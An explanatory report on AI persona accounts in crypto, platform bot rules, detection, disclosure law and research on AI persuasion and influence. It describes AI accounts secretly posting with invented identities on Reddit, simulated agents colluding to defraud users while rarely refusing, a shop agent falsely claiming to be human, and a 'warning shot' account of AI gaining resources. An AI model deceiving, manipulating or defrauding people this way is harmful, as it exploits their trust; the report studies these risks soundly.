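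Market manipulation law can also apply to coins that aren't securities. Cahill's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2026) warns that digital collectibles may be commodities, in which case the Commodity Futures Trading Commission can pursue fraud and manipulation involving them. In 2021 the commission accused the software entrepreneur John McAfee of buying obscure coins, praising them on Twitter and selling after the price rose. A persona account would be well suited to the same scheme.

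Ayrey, who held GOAT himself, seems to have understood the danger. In the October 2024 statement, as quoted by ChainCatcher, he said he hadn't traded since the excitement began because "I know too much about how it works internally, and it's not fair". That was a sensible rule, but it isn't clear that American law would have required it. Insider trading cases usually involve information that someone has taken or misused in breach of a duty, and an operator who trades before his own persona's post may not have taken information from anyone.

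MiCA addresses this more directly. Its definition of manipulation includes taking a position in a token, voicing an opinion about it in the media and profiting from the effect without properly disclosing the conflict of interest. An operator who bought a coin, released a favorable post and sold an hour later would fit that description whether or not the post was true. Ayrey said he had not sold. Disclosure could also be harder than it looks for a persona, because most followers will never inspect its wallet, even if it is public.

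### Whose intent, if a model wrote the words?

Fraud and manipulation usually require a guilty state of mind. No court will look for one in a language model, so the evidence has to concern what some human knew or wanted. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a simpler version of this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after trading software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price during a technical failure. The court looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades. This worked because the program always did the same thing in the same situation. But a persona's operator often doesn't know what the model will write, and the framework's creator knows even less.

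A persona might falsely announce that a large exchange will list its token. If the operator read the draft, knew it was false and released it, his intent is no harder to prove than if he had typed it. If he generated 20 drafts and picked the only one with the announcement, the rejected drafts would be excellent evidence against him. If the account was running unattended, prosecutors would have to look at how he had set it up. Telling it to raise the token's price by any means would suggest at least recklessness, but telling it to be funny would not, unless he had seen similar lies before and left the software running.

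The trades may be more informative than the words. The owner of one wallet bought RUSSELL just before the persona's post and sold just after it, as though they knew what was coming. To prove manipulation, an investigator would still have to connect that owner with the spam that planted the word. If that connection were proven, the manipulator would be a stranger who used the model, and Ayrey would be, at worst, a careless publisher.

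European regulators can act against false information more easily. Under MiCA, spreading a misleading signal about a token can be manipulation if the person knew or ought to have known that it was misleading. An operator who never reads the posts would struggle to plead ignorance.

### Investors go to court

Burwick Law, an American firm that represents crypto buyers, has brought the best-known suits. In January 2025 buyers sued the company that runs pump.fun in a New York federal court, arguing that it had helped to sell unregistered securities. One plaintiff, Diego Aguilar, had bought several coins there, including Griffain, a token tied to an AI agent project. A month later the SEC staff published their view of memecoins, which made the securities argument much harder to make.

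The plaintiffs amended their complaint that July, adding Solana Labs and others as defendants. They accused the defendants of racketeering and described pump.fun as a kind of rigged casino. US law bars private racketeering claims that rest on securities fraud, so the SEC's view that memecoins aren't securities could help this version of the case. In December 2025 the judge allowed another amended complaint, which drew on thousands of internal messages from an informant. The decision let the plaintiffs add allegations but didn't establish that they were true.

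The suit over ai16z is more directly about AI. Gorka Pikabea, a resident of Spain, sued Eliza Labs, Walters, Sebastian Quinn-Watson and the ai16z organization in the same court, according to ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*. ClaimDepot dates the filing to 20 April 2026, while Blockport's *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud* dates it to 21 April. Pikabea wanted to represent everyone who bought the token since its launch in October 2024. The complaint alleged that the defendants marketed a fake AI project, misrepresented its ties to Andreessen Horowitz and diverted money to insiders.

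The allegation about the AI would have been the most interesting to test. Eliza is real software that other people have used, so the dispute would presumably have been over how much of the fund's investing the AI did. Public trading records can't show that, but a court could have ordered the defendants to hand over prompts, logs and private messages.

The case ended before that happened. On 5 August 2026, The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reported that Walters had settled with the project's remaining treasury and available funds. He said that its foundation was closing and that he would never support or launch another token linked to Eliza. A settlement isn't an admission, and it leaves no ruling on whether ai16z was a security or its AI a sham. It came less than four months after the suit began, and a deal with the person who filed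 a proposed class action doesn't automatically pay the other buyers. Any who still want their money back would now be pursuing a project that, by its founder's account, has spent its remaining funds.

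## How do social platforms treat accounts run by AI?

Most large platforms allow AI-run accounts if the operator labels them and they don't pester strangers. X, where Truth Terminal and most crypto personas post, has tightened its rules considerably since 2024. A persona like Truth Terminal could still post there in late 2026, but it would need X's written approval to reply to people automatically.

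### X's rules

In March 2020, Twitter (now X) began requiring developers to label bots and identify the people running them, according to Engadget's *Twitter's new rules require labels for 'high-quality' bots* (2020). An account that posts through X's application programming interface (API), which lets outside software use the platform, must still display an "Automated" label, name its operator in its bio and link to an account that a human manages. X suggests writing "Bot by @yourcompany" in the bio. It also bans bots from impersonating humans.

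X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, allow automated posts for entertainment or novelty, which covers most of what a persona publishes. The rules for replies are stricter. An automated account may reply only to people who have invited contact, for example by replying to one of its posts. Following the account doesn't count. The account may send only one reply per interaction and must stop when asked. Any bot that writes its replies with AI needs X's approval in advance. Automated replies also can't contain profanity or other sensitive content unless the recipient has clearly agreed to receive it, so an account that promotes the Goatse Gospel could struggle to comply.

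Some Eliza setups answer mentions by default, so an operator who turns one on without applying to X for approval probably breaks its rules within a day. It is less clear whether a reply counts as automated if a person approves it, as Ayrey did.

The table shows the main changes in 2025 and 2026. Several come from X's *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of its developer changelog. The ban on paid posting comes from TodayOnChain's *X users celebrate crackdown on ‘plague’ of AI-led reply spam*, and the July removals come from The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). The last three rows come from Hutchinson's *X launches API for business chatbot accounts* (2026) and two later articles, *X adds liveness check to counter bots* and *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*.

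| Date | What X did |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Removed likes and follows from free API access |
| January 2026 | Banned apps that reward users with tokens or cash for posting |
| 6 February 2026 | Introduced payment per request |
| 23 February 2026 | Limited API replies to posts whose author had mentioned or quoted the replying account |
| April 2026 | Removed likes, follows and quote posts from all self-serve API access |
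| July 2026 | Removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts |
| August 2026 | Opened official bot accounts for businesses, with an "automated by @owner" tag |
| October 2026 | Began asking suspected bots to prove that a human runs them |
| November 2026 | Showed a test of automatic labels on AI-generated posts |

X said the 23 February change was a response to spam generated by language models. Nikita Bier, its head of product, called the plan "Operation Kill the bots", according to PiunikaWeb (2026). In July he wrote that using AI to engage with people "without a human in the loop" ran counter to X's mission. Search Engine Journal quotes him as saying that most of the spammers posted about AI to build an audience and attract paid promotions from AI companies. The January ban addressed a similar incentive in crypto, where apps had been paying people in tokens to post.

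Running a persona account that follows X's rules has become cheap. *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) describes the previous choice as a $200 or a $5,000 plan. X now charges 1.5 cents for a post, 20 cents for a post containing a link, and one cent for a reply to someone who mentioned the account. An operator who posted 11 times a day, Eliza's usual pace, and sent 50 such replies a day would pay about $20 a month, plus a little for reading mentions. Large commercial users still need an Enterprise plan, which the February limit on replies doesn't affect.

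### Eliza Labs v. X

Eliza Labs, which develops the ElizaOS framework, and its founder, Shaw Walters, lost their X accounts in June 2025. They claimed that X tried to charge them an unreasonable fee, then shut them out and copied their work.

CryptoSlate's *Eliza Labs files antitrust lawsuit against X, alleging AI agent monopolization* reports that X and Eliza Labs met at X's headquarters in February 2025, and that X then demanded that Eliza Labs buy an Enterprise license for $600,000 a year, about 30 times the roughly $20,000 it was already paying. The complaint, quoted in The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions*, says that X pressured Eliza Labs to buy the license in the weeks before the suspensions, and that the suspensions came without warning.

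Walters said that X then asked for detailed technical documents during discussions about restoring the accounts. The Defiant reports that he and his company complied with a cease-and-desist order, but X still refused to reactivate the accounts. In July Musk's AI company, xAI, released Ani, an animated companion chatbot. Eliza Labs claimed that xAI had used its information to build nearly identical features, including 3D avatars, voice and telephone calls.

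Eliza Labs and Walters sued X for monopolization under the Sherman Act on 27 August 2025, in federal court in San Francisco. They called the license a "pretextual barrier" meant to keep out small developers and open-source competitors (MLex, 2025).

X's main success in court was procedural. In October it got the case moved to Texas because Eliza Labs had agreed to a clause specifying where disputes would be heard, according to Law360's *Eliza Labs, Inc. et al v. X Corporation* (2025). In November the plaintiffs added xAI as a defendant and contested the move, according to MLex's *Eliza Labs filed second amended US antitrust complaint against X Corp., xAI* (2025). The two sides then agreed to drop the case. MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025) reports that on 29 December the court granted Eliza Labs' own motion to dismiss its claims with prejudice,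 which means it can't bring them again. The court never decided whether X had copied anything or priced the license unfairly, and it isn't clear from the dismissal what, if anything, Eliza Labs got in return.

The claim about copying looks weaker than the one about the fee. According to the complaint, X extracted information from June to August, but xAI released Ani in July, so some of the information came too late to help with the launch. Eliza's code was also public, so xAI could have read much of it anyway. A thirtyfold fee increase followed by a suspension could well push out a small competitor, but American antitrust law seldom forces a company to deal with its rivals. X might also have had an ordinary reason for the suspensions. Early versions of Eliza could bypass the API by logging in to X with a username and password, which X forbids, and X suspended several other crypto accounts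 that June, including pump.fun's.

### Meta, Reddit and Bluesky

Meta makes its own AI characters. In 2023 it gave several of them Instagram and Facebook profiles, labeled as AI managed by Meta. Hardly anyone noticed until December 2024, when a Meta executive told the *Financial Times* that he expected AI characters to have accounts much as people do. Users then found the old profiles, including "Liv", which was presented as a proud Black queer mother. The chatbot's replies to *Washington Post* columnist Karen Attiah said that its creators included no Black people, but chatbots are unreliable sources on who made them. Meta deleted the profiles in January 2025. It still lets users design their own characters, with AI labels, but it suspended teenagers' access to these characters in January 2026.

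Reddit allows useful bots and leaves much of the policy on AI writing to each forum. It became stricter after researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. The researchers' accounts posed as people including a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In March 2026 Reddit announced that it would label automated accounts and require accounts that behave suspiciously to verify that a human runs them. People may still use AI to write posts under their own accounts if the forum permits it.

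Bluesky, a smaller network with open software, asks developers to let a bot interact only with people who have tagged it. Operators can label their own accounts as bots. Outsiders can also run labeling services, and users can choose one that hides AI accounts.

A persona with a known operator would probably be easiest to run on Bluesky, where it can reply without special approval. On Meta's platforms, it would fit best as a character made with Meta's own tools, which would give Meta much more control over it than X has over Truth Terminal.

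### Moltbook

Moltbook reverses the usual policy, because only AI agents are supposed to post while people watch. Matt Schlicht launched it in January 2026, and Meta has owned it since March. Wilson and colleagues counted over 200,000 "human-verified" agents and two million posts that spring.

On Moltbook, "human-verified" means that a person has claimed the agent, originally by posting a code on X. The claim identifies an owner but doesn't show that software wrote the posts. In February the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had exposed about 1.5 million agents' access keys, which anyone could have used to post as those agents. The database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 agents each. People could also post by sending Moltbook's servers an ordinary web request. Moltbook later added a test in which an agent must solve a garbled arithmetic problem, but a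 person can paste the problem into a chatbot.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) estimates how many agents were being steered by humans. Agents running on OpenClaw normally wake at regular intervals, while people prompt them at irregular ones. Li measured how irregularly each agent posted using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 28, 30, 32 and 30 minutes give about 0.05, while gaps of 2, 3, 5 and 110 minutes, which have the same average, give about 1.5. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

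By this measure, 15.3% of active agents were autonomous and 54.8% were human-influenced, with the rest in between. None of six viral episodes began with a clearly autonomous agent. The method can misclassify agents, since one that posts only when mentioned will look human-influenced even if nobody is steering it, and a person can make an agent look autonomous by scheduling dictated posts every half hour. The 54.8% is therefore a rough estimate, but it is good reason to doubt that Moltbook's strangest posts show what agents do when left alone. Even the agents that posted regularly followed personality files often written by people.

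### Why detection is hard

**Account behavior** reveals crude bots, which post too fast or all night, but better bots can avoid these patterns. Shangbin Feng and colleagues found in *What Does the Bot Say?* (2024) that language models could rewrite a bot's posts and adjust its connections so that existing detectors performed up to 29.6% worse. In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer identified 1,140 accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT, many of them promoting crypto websites. The researchers found the accounts because some had accidentally posted refusals containing the phrase "as an AI language model". A standard bot detector could not distinguish these accounts from human ones.

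People also struggle to tell models from humans. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, participants chatted for five minutes with a human and a model, then guessed which was which. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a persona, they picked it as the human 73% of the time.

**Text classifiers** look for statistical patterns in writing. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in 2023, after it had caught only 26% of AI-written text in a test and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. The best commercial detectors have since become far more accurate on long passages, but posts on X are usually short. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), Hillary Dawkins and colleagues generated about half a million social media posts and found that detection was much harder when the posts came from a private fine-tuned model, which is the kind Truth Terminal uses.

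Even a good classifier wrongly flags many people when most accounts are human. Suppose 2% of a million accounts are AI, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of humans. It flags 18,000 AI accounts and 9,800 people, so more than a third of the flagged accounts are human. X's planned labels would explain why a post was flagged and let its author object, which should help, although Hutchinson warns that false positives could still annoy creators.

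**Proof of personhood** requires someone to show that they are human. X's version uses a selfie video or a fingerprint or face scan on the user's phone. An operator can pass the check himself and then let a model write the posts, so the check is nearly useless for deciding whether a given account is an AI persona. It does make running thousands of accounts harder, because each one needs a cooperative person.

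**Watermarks** hide a signal in a model's output. In one common method, the software uses each word to split the vocabulary secretly into "green" and "red" halves, then makes the model favor green for the next word. Ordinary text should be about 50% green. The chance that it would have at least 140 green words out of 200 is less than one in ten million, but the chance of at least 28 out of 40, the same share, is about 0.8%. An account's posts taken together can therefore be strong evidence, even though a single post is weak evidence.

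Such a watermark covers words but can miss actions such as liking or following. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMark*, hide an identification number in an agent's choices of what to do next. Suppose the model gives "reply" a 50% chance, "repost" 30% and "ignore" 20%. The software splits these chances into groups within which every option is equally likely:

| Group | Chance of using it | Chance of each option in it |
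|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 20% | 100% |
| Reply or repost | 20% | 50% |
| Reply, repost or ignore | 60% | 33.3% |

A secret key determines the group, and the hidden number determines the choice within it. "Reply" still comes up 50% of the time (20% + 10% + 20%), so the agent should behave as it did before. In this example, each action carries a little over one bit on average, so a 32-bit number would take about 30 actions. Someone with the key and a log of the actions and their probabilities can recover the number, even if part of the log is missing.

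The method could help an honest operator prove which agent did something, but it doesn't help X find dishonest operators, because they wouldn't install it or hand over the log. Text watermarks on open models have the same weakness, since whoever runs the model can turn them off.

### When the law requires disclosure

California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, prohibits using a bot to deceive Californians about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or nearly all, not made by a person. The law doesn't require every bot to identify itself, but clear disclosure protects the operator.

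Truth Terminal would almost certainly comply with the law, since Ayrey has openly presented it as an AI. His approval of its posts might even put it outside the legal definition. The law also wouldn't cover a human posing as an AI.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is broader because it doesn't depend on an intent to deceive. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know by the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text so that machines can detect it, though the EU planned to give systems already on the market a few more months to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small businesses.

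Ayrey probably counts as a provider, since he built the system from Llama, and the Act can apply to providers outside the EU if people there use the output. A visible label on his replies should satisfy the first duty. A statement in the bio might not, because most people see a reply in their feed without opening the profile. X's *About automated account labels* explains that its label may also appear on posts, which would solve this. Machine-readable marking is a bigger problem, since fine-tuning a model doesn't add a watermark. X's *Create Posts* includes a "made_with_ai" setting that might serve as the mark, if regulators accept one that disappears when someone copies the text.

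The Act also requires disclosure of AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This requirement might apply to a persona's market commentary, though not to its crude jokes.

### Do labels protect people?

Disclosing that a seller is a bot can greatly reduce sales. In a field experiment published in 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues had a chatbot make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. The chatbot sold as well as skilled employees when it didn't disclose that it was a bot. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers who knew it was a bot found it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though it was equally competent.

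Labels appear to have less effect on beliefs. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy that were labeled as the work of an AI, labeled as the work of a human expert, or unlabeled. The arguments moved opinions by almost ten points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed the labels. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) did find that an AI label made headlines seem less accurate, but this was true of both true and false headlines, so the label didn't help readers tell them apart.

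These results support labels as a matter of honesty, since many customers evidently care whether they are talking to a person. They are much weaker evidence that labels prevent manipulation. Readers can't learn from a label whether an argument is sound, who holds the coin a persona is promoting, or how many drafts the operator discarded.

In crypto, labeling an account as automated may help the seller. GOAT's price fell when traders suspected that a human was writing Truth Terminal's posts, so an official "Automated" label would have reassured them. Twitter's *The secret world of good bots* reported that people found content more trustworthy when they knew more about who was sharing it, starting with whether the account was automated. That trust is useful for an earthquake alert account, but it would also help a memecoin promoter. Buyers of GOAT would have learned more from a notice that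 Ayrey approved the posts and held the coin.

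## Are these cases early evidence of AI acquiring influence and resources?

Truth Terminal is early evidence of AI acquiring influence and resources if it gained followers and money through its own actions and could then use them to gain more. It had followers and, on paper, a great deal of money. But many people helped it, so the answer depends on how much of the work they did.

The claim that these cases are early evidence of AI acquiring influence and resources has five parts. The AI has an aim, chooses a means that suits it, gets people to act, controls what they hand over, and uses it for further ends. A case is less alarming if any of these is missing. For instance, a system that gets people to act but never controls the proceeds mostly serves as effective promotion for whoever does control them.

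### Truth Terminal, link by link

| Link | What happened | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| An aim | The model kept returning to goatse for months | Partly |
| A means chosen for the aim | It proposed a coin and a film but produced neither | Poorly |
| An effect on people | Ayrey, Andreessen and many traders acted on its posts | Well |
| Control of the proceeds | Ayrey, and later a committee, held the keys | Not at all |
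| Use for further ends | Early followers made later posts more influential, but people decided how to spend the money | Partly for attention, hardly for money |

A system can have an aim without consciousness or desire. A chess program aims at checkmate in that it looks for another route when its opponent blocks the first. Truth Terminal's model kept returning to the same subjects, but there is little sign that it tried another route when one failed. According to the LessWrong reconstruction, the account posted about launching a coin only once in the three months between Andreessen's grant and GOAT. A system that aimed to have its own coin would presumably have posted about it more often, unless Ayrey held those posts back.

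Other people also supplied the means of acquiring wealth. A stranger created GOAT, and an X user then offered to send the account some coins if it shared a Solana address, as Lazar recounts. The account replied with the address, which required much less ability than devising a way to get rich.

The evidence is strongest for the effect on people. Ayrey built tools because of what the model wrote, Andreessen sent bitcoin, and a post about a dog's name moved the price of RUSSELL within minutes.

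The case falls short of an AI acquiring resources because Truth Terminal could act only through Ayrey and did not control the proceeds. Lazar mentions that many people tried to trick it into sending them its funds, which was pointless for the same reason.

Attention can build on itself without anyone signing a payment. The account gained followers from its exchange with Andreessen in July, and those followers made its endorsement valuable in October. The endorsement then brought press coverage and more followers. Ayrey still had to approve the posts, so the model couldn't use its audience on its own. But the persona's existing influence did help it gain more, and no one can show that its money grew in the same way.

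### Why it might be a warning

The LessWrong post calls Truth Terminal a "warning shot", an early and fairly harmless failure that shows what a worse one could look like. On this view, the model was promoting the Goatse Gospel, a goal it had picked up from its training data, and the rise in GOAT was a side effect rather than the result of any desire for money.

Ayrey described the episode as "a shot across the bow" from a future in which AI agents take part in the human economy. He told Agnew that it would not have been difficult to make something like Truth Terminal two or three years earlier. Agnew added that humans have no psychological machinery for dealing with entities that seem to have empathy, since they have never met any. If she is right, a persona only needs to be likable enough to exploit this weakness in its audience.

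The LessWrong article then describes a much larger hypothetical case. According to the article, the investment firm BlackRock already uses AI to guide decisions about roughly $10 trillion, and a similar system connected to a popular social media bot could nudge markets in its own favor and trade on the movements. But RUSSELL was a tiny memecoin, and the social media post that moved its price could hardly have moved the shares of a large company.

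Posts can move large markets if people trust the source, though. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value within minutes before recovering. Truth Terminal had a reputation for crude jokes and an audience, but no such credibility. To have the same effect, an AI would need a reputation for accuracy, which is harder to build.

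### Why it might only be a story about crypto

The source of Truth Terminal's money counts against treating it as early evidence of AI acquiring influence and resources. A stranger created the token, and the fortune came from gifts by other strangers, who often wanted publicity for their own coins. Crypto traders had already put billions of dollars into dog-themed memecoins, so they hardly needed an AI to manipulate them into buying another memecoin.

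Sensational stories about AI also tend to have the same few weaknesses: somebody gave the system a lot of help behind the scenes, the result was a fluke, or people were impressed mainly because an AI had done it. Truth Terminal has the first weakness, since Ayrey selected its posts, and the third, since GOAT's price fell when traders thought a human was writing them. Its success is less clearly a fluke. Its mention of RUSSELL had a similar but smaller effect, though few of its many imitators did nearly as well.

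Someone who takes the warning seriously can answer that gifts are what a persuasive system would obtain. A television preacher whose viewers mail him checks has acquired resources without trading anything. Crypto also matters, however foolish its traders are, because software can receive money there more easily than anywhere else. If AI systems do start to accumulate wealth, crypto is a likely place for them to begin.

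A skeptic can reply that a preacher decides how to spend donations, whereas Truth Terminal's gifts went to wallets that people controlled. The skeptic can also argue that the givers would probably have sent coins to anything with a large enough audience. This second objection seems right for the coins that came with a request for promotion. It is weaker for Andreessen's grant, because he had read the model's posts, bargained with it and expected nothing in return.

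The political scientist Kevin Munger thinks instead that tools like this will serve people who want others to send them money. This fits the record better than either of the other positions. On this view, the model's lack of desires isn't very reassuring, because an operator who wants money can use the model's charm to get it. Munger's view also suggests that the pattern could extend beyond crypto, since people ask strangers for money in many other settings. But it leaves room for the LessWrong position, because operators don't always get the persona they intended. Ayrey set out to build a copy of himself, but a bug in his code produced a persona that preached obscenity.

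### Mr. Goxx, the hamster who traded crypto

In June 2021 two friends in Germany connected a hamster's cage to a crypto trading account. The hamster, Mr. Goxx, ran in a wheel that selected a currency, and the tunnel he then went through determined whether the account bought or sold it. His owners streamed the sessions online. The account made 95 trades in the first month and lost 7.3%, but by September it was up nearly 20%, and news organizations around the world reported that he was beating many professional investors. This took no skill, because Bitcoin rose by about the same amount over those months.

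Mr. Goxx did not know he was trading, yet he attracted wide attention, his actions moved money, and commentators compared him to famous financiers. His trading was also more automated than Truth Terminal's, because his tunnels triggered orders without anyone approving them.

Attention and money are weak evidence of agency because novelty acts can attract them too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a famous non-human trader is really pursuing wealth, and that 60% of genuine wealth-seekers would attract this much attention and money, compared with 40% of novelty acts. This evidence would multiply the odds by 60/40, or 1.5, from 1:9 to 1.5:9, raising the probability from 10% to only about 14%. The percentages are invented, but the result will be similar as long as novelty acts can do nearly as well as real agents.

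The comparison with Mr. Goxx doesn't extend to language, since he could not have answered Andreessen, asked for a grant or listed what he would spend it on. What a model writes to a particular person, and whether that person then does something they otherwise wouldn't have done, is much better evidence of influence than the size of a wallet. Researchers can measure this effect by comparing people who receive a model's arguments with people who don't.

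### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview was the best-known attempt to measure this among people who didn't know they were in a study. The forum suits the purpose because members who post an opinion award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' abstract, covers 1,061 posts that AI-run accounts replied to between November 2024 and March 2025.

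For each post, software first checked that a model could answer without knowing about recent events. It then randomly assigned the post to one of three methods and generated 16 replies. Another model compared the replies in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the winner was posted after a delay of usually about 15 minutes. A researcher checked each reply for harmful content before it was posted. Ayrey also chose among Truth Terminal's drafts, but in this study a model did most of the choosing.

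| Method | What the model had to work with | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalized | The post, plus the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics as guessed by a model | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Community style | The post, with a model fine-tuned on replies that had earned deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
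| Human commenters | Whatever they knew | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The personalized replies did better than 99% of the forum's regular commenters. The generic replies did about as well, so guessing the author's details added almost nothing. The accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. According to the abstract, no user suggested that an AI had written the comments.

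These results are less solid than they look. The researchers excluded posts that users later deleted, which left only 478. If the three groups were about the same size, the findings rest on roughly 70 deltas. People may have been less likely to delete a post after a satisfying exchange, which would inflate the rate. Even if none of the excluded posts would have produced a delta, the rate would be between 6% and 7%, still more than twice the human figure. The comparison with humans is also uneven, because many people comment without much effort, while each AI reply was selected over 15 others. A delta can also be a courtesy, and nobody checked whether the people who awarded them still held the new opinion a month later.

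Some of the persuasion may have come from lying. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed the 1,532 comments in the archive that the forum's moderators released. It found that 43% claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal history, that a language model can't have, and about 65% appealed to personal experience. The archive doesn't show which method produced which comment, so we can't tell from it whether the invented personal details made the replies more convincing.

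### Objections to the experiment

The forum's members never consented to take part, and its rules prohibited AI-written comments. One account posed as a victim of rape. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University thought the study had damaged the forum, because members would now have to wonder whether they were arguing with bots.

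The researchers replied that telling people would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. At first the university largely sided with them. It said the risks were minimal and suppressing publication would be disproportionate, although it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Its ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but the committee's decisions were "not legally binding", according to a spokesperson quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers did not follow the recommendations. They eventually apologized, dropped their plans to publish and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

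The argument that the experiment was necessary is hard to accept. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on its members. Researchers can't use that method to learn how someone would react in a live argument, but they can recruit volunteers, and later teams have learned a good deal that way.

### Persuasion needs an opening

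*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison so far between AI and skilled human persuaders. AI systems and people tried to change participants' opinions on British political issues in text chats lasting about 14 minutes. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI systems moved participants 8.2 points more than ordinary recruits did and 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had picked the issues and done eight hours of paid research. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

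The donation result is good evidence for Munger's view. A model can get people to give money. In this case the researchers chose where the money went, but an operator with worse intentions could send it elsewhere.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A persona on X usually writes short posts, so it probably gives up part of this advantage, but it can talk to far more people at once than a debater can.

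All these people had agreed to a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who hadn't agreed to discuss the subject. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's opinion of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

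Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. If the monthly payment had been on a ballot, the quiet method would have changed about 1% of votes and the open one 21%. Much of the difference arose because the quiet method had few opportunities to bring up the payment. The chatbot never raised the subject with 40% of the group, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

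Opportunity can't explain all of the difference, because a passing remark is also much weaker than an argument. Assuming the quiet method had no effect on people who never encountered it, its effect on the other 60% was still only about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

Truth Terminal attracted followers by being funny before it persuaded anyone of anything. Whenever Ayrey released a post, it could bring up goatse or a coin to an audience that wanted to hear more. Entertainment may therefore matter more to an AI's influence than skill in argument. The same experiment also suggests that a persona would probably lose its followers if they felt it was manipulating them.

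### Colluding agents in a simulation

The experiments on persuasion don't show whether models would choose their own methods if someone gave them a dishonest goal. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) put 110 AI agents on a simulated social network. A hundred played ordinary users with varied ages and personalities. The other ten had instructions to deceive as many of these users as possible into transferring money, but could decide how to do it and whether to work together. They could post, comment and send private messages, and they started with ready-made fraudulent posts.

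When the model DeepSeek-R1 played the fraudsters, they defrauded 41 of the 100 users. In a run where the fraudsters couldn't confer privately, the figure fell to 17. In the first run, several fraudsters often approached the same victim, and they commented on one another's posts to make the posts more visible. Longer conversations also helped the fraudsters, with about 11% of private chats ending in a payment within five rounds and 60% within 40.

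Most other models did much worse. GPT-4o and the largest Llama model each defrauded four users, in Llama's case partly because it often chose to do nothing. In general, though, more capable models were better at fraud, and few refused. Of the others, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but only 0.3% of the time.

These results support only limited conclusions about people, because the victims were copies of a medium-sized model, Qwen-2.5-32B, and no real money changed hands. When another DeepSeek model, V3, played the fraudster, 11% of the Qwen victims lost money, but only 1% did when the victims were copies of a stronger model. Humans might resemble either model, or neither. One fraudster for every ten users is also a high ratio, and at one for every fifty, the share of victims who lost money fell to 1.4%.

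The simulation is more informative about tactics. The researchers supplied the aim, but the agents worked out much of the division of labor themselves, which is some evidence for the second link in the chain. The results on defenses are also encouraging. Warning labels did little, but when a monitoring model banned suspicious accounts, the share of users defrauded by DeepSeek-V3 agents fell from 15% to 3%. The monitor caught about three-quarters of the fraudsters without banning any innocent users. Getting the simulated users to warn one another worked about as well.

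### Agents with a bank account

Since 2025 the company Andon Labs has let AI agents run small businesses with real customers. The first was a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office that Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces the instructions, which told the model that its task was "to generate profits" and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claude lost money, claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer, and sold metal cubes at a loss after Anthropic's staff goaded it into doing so.

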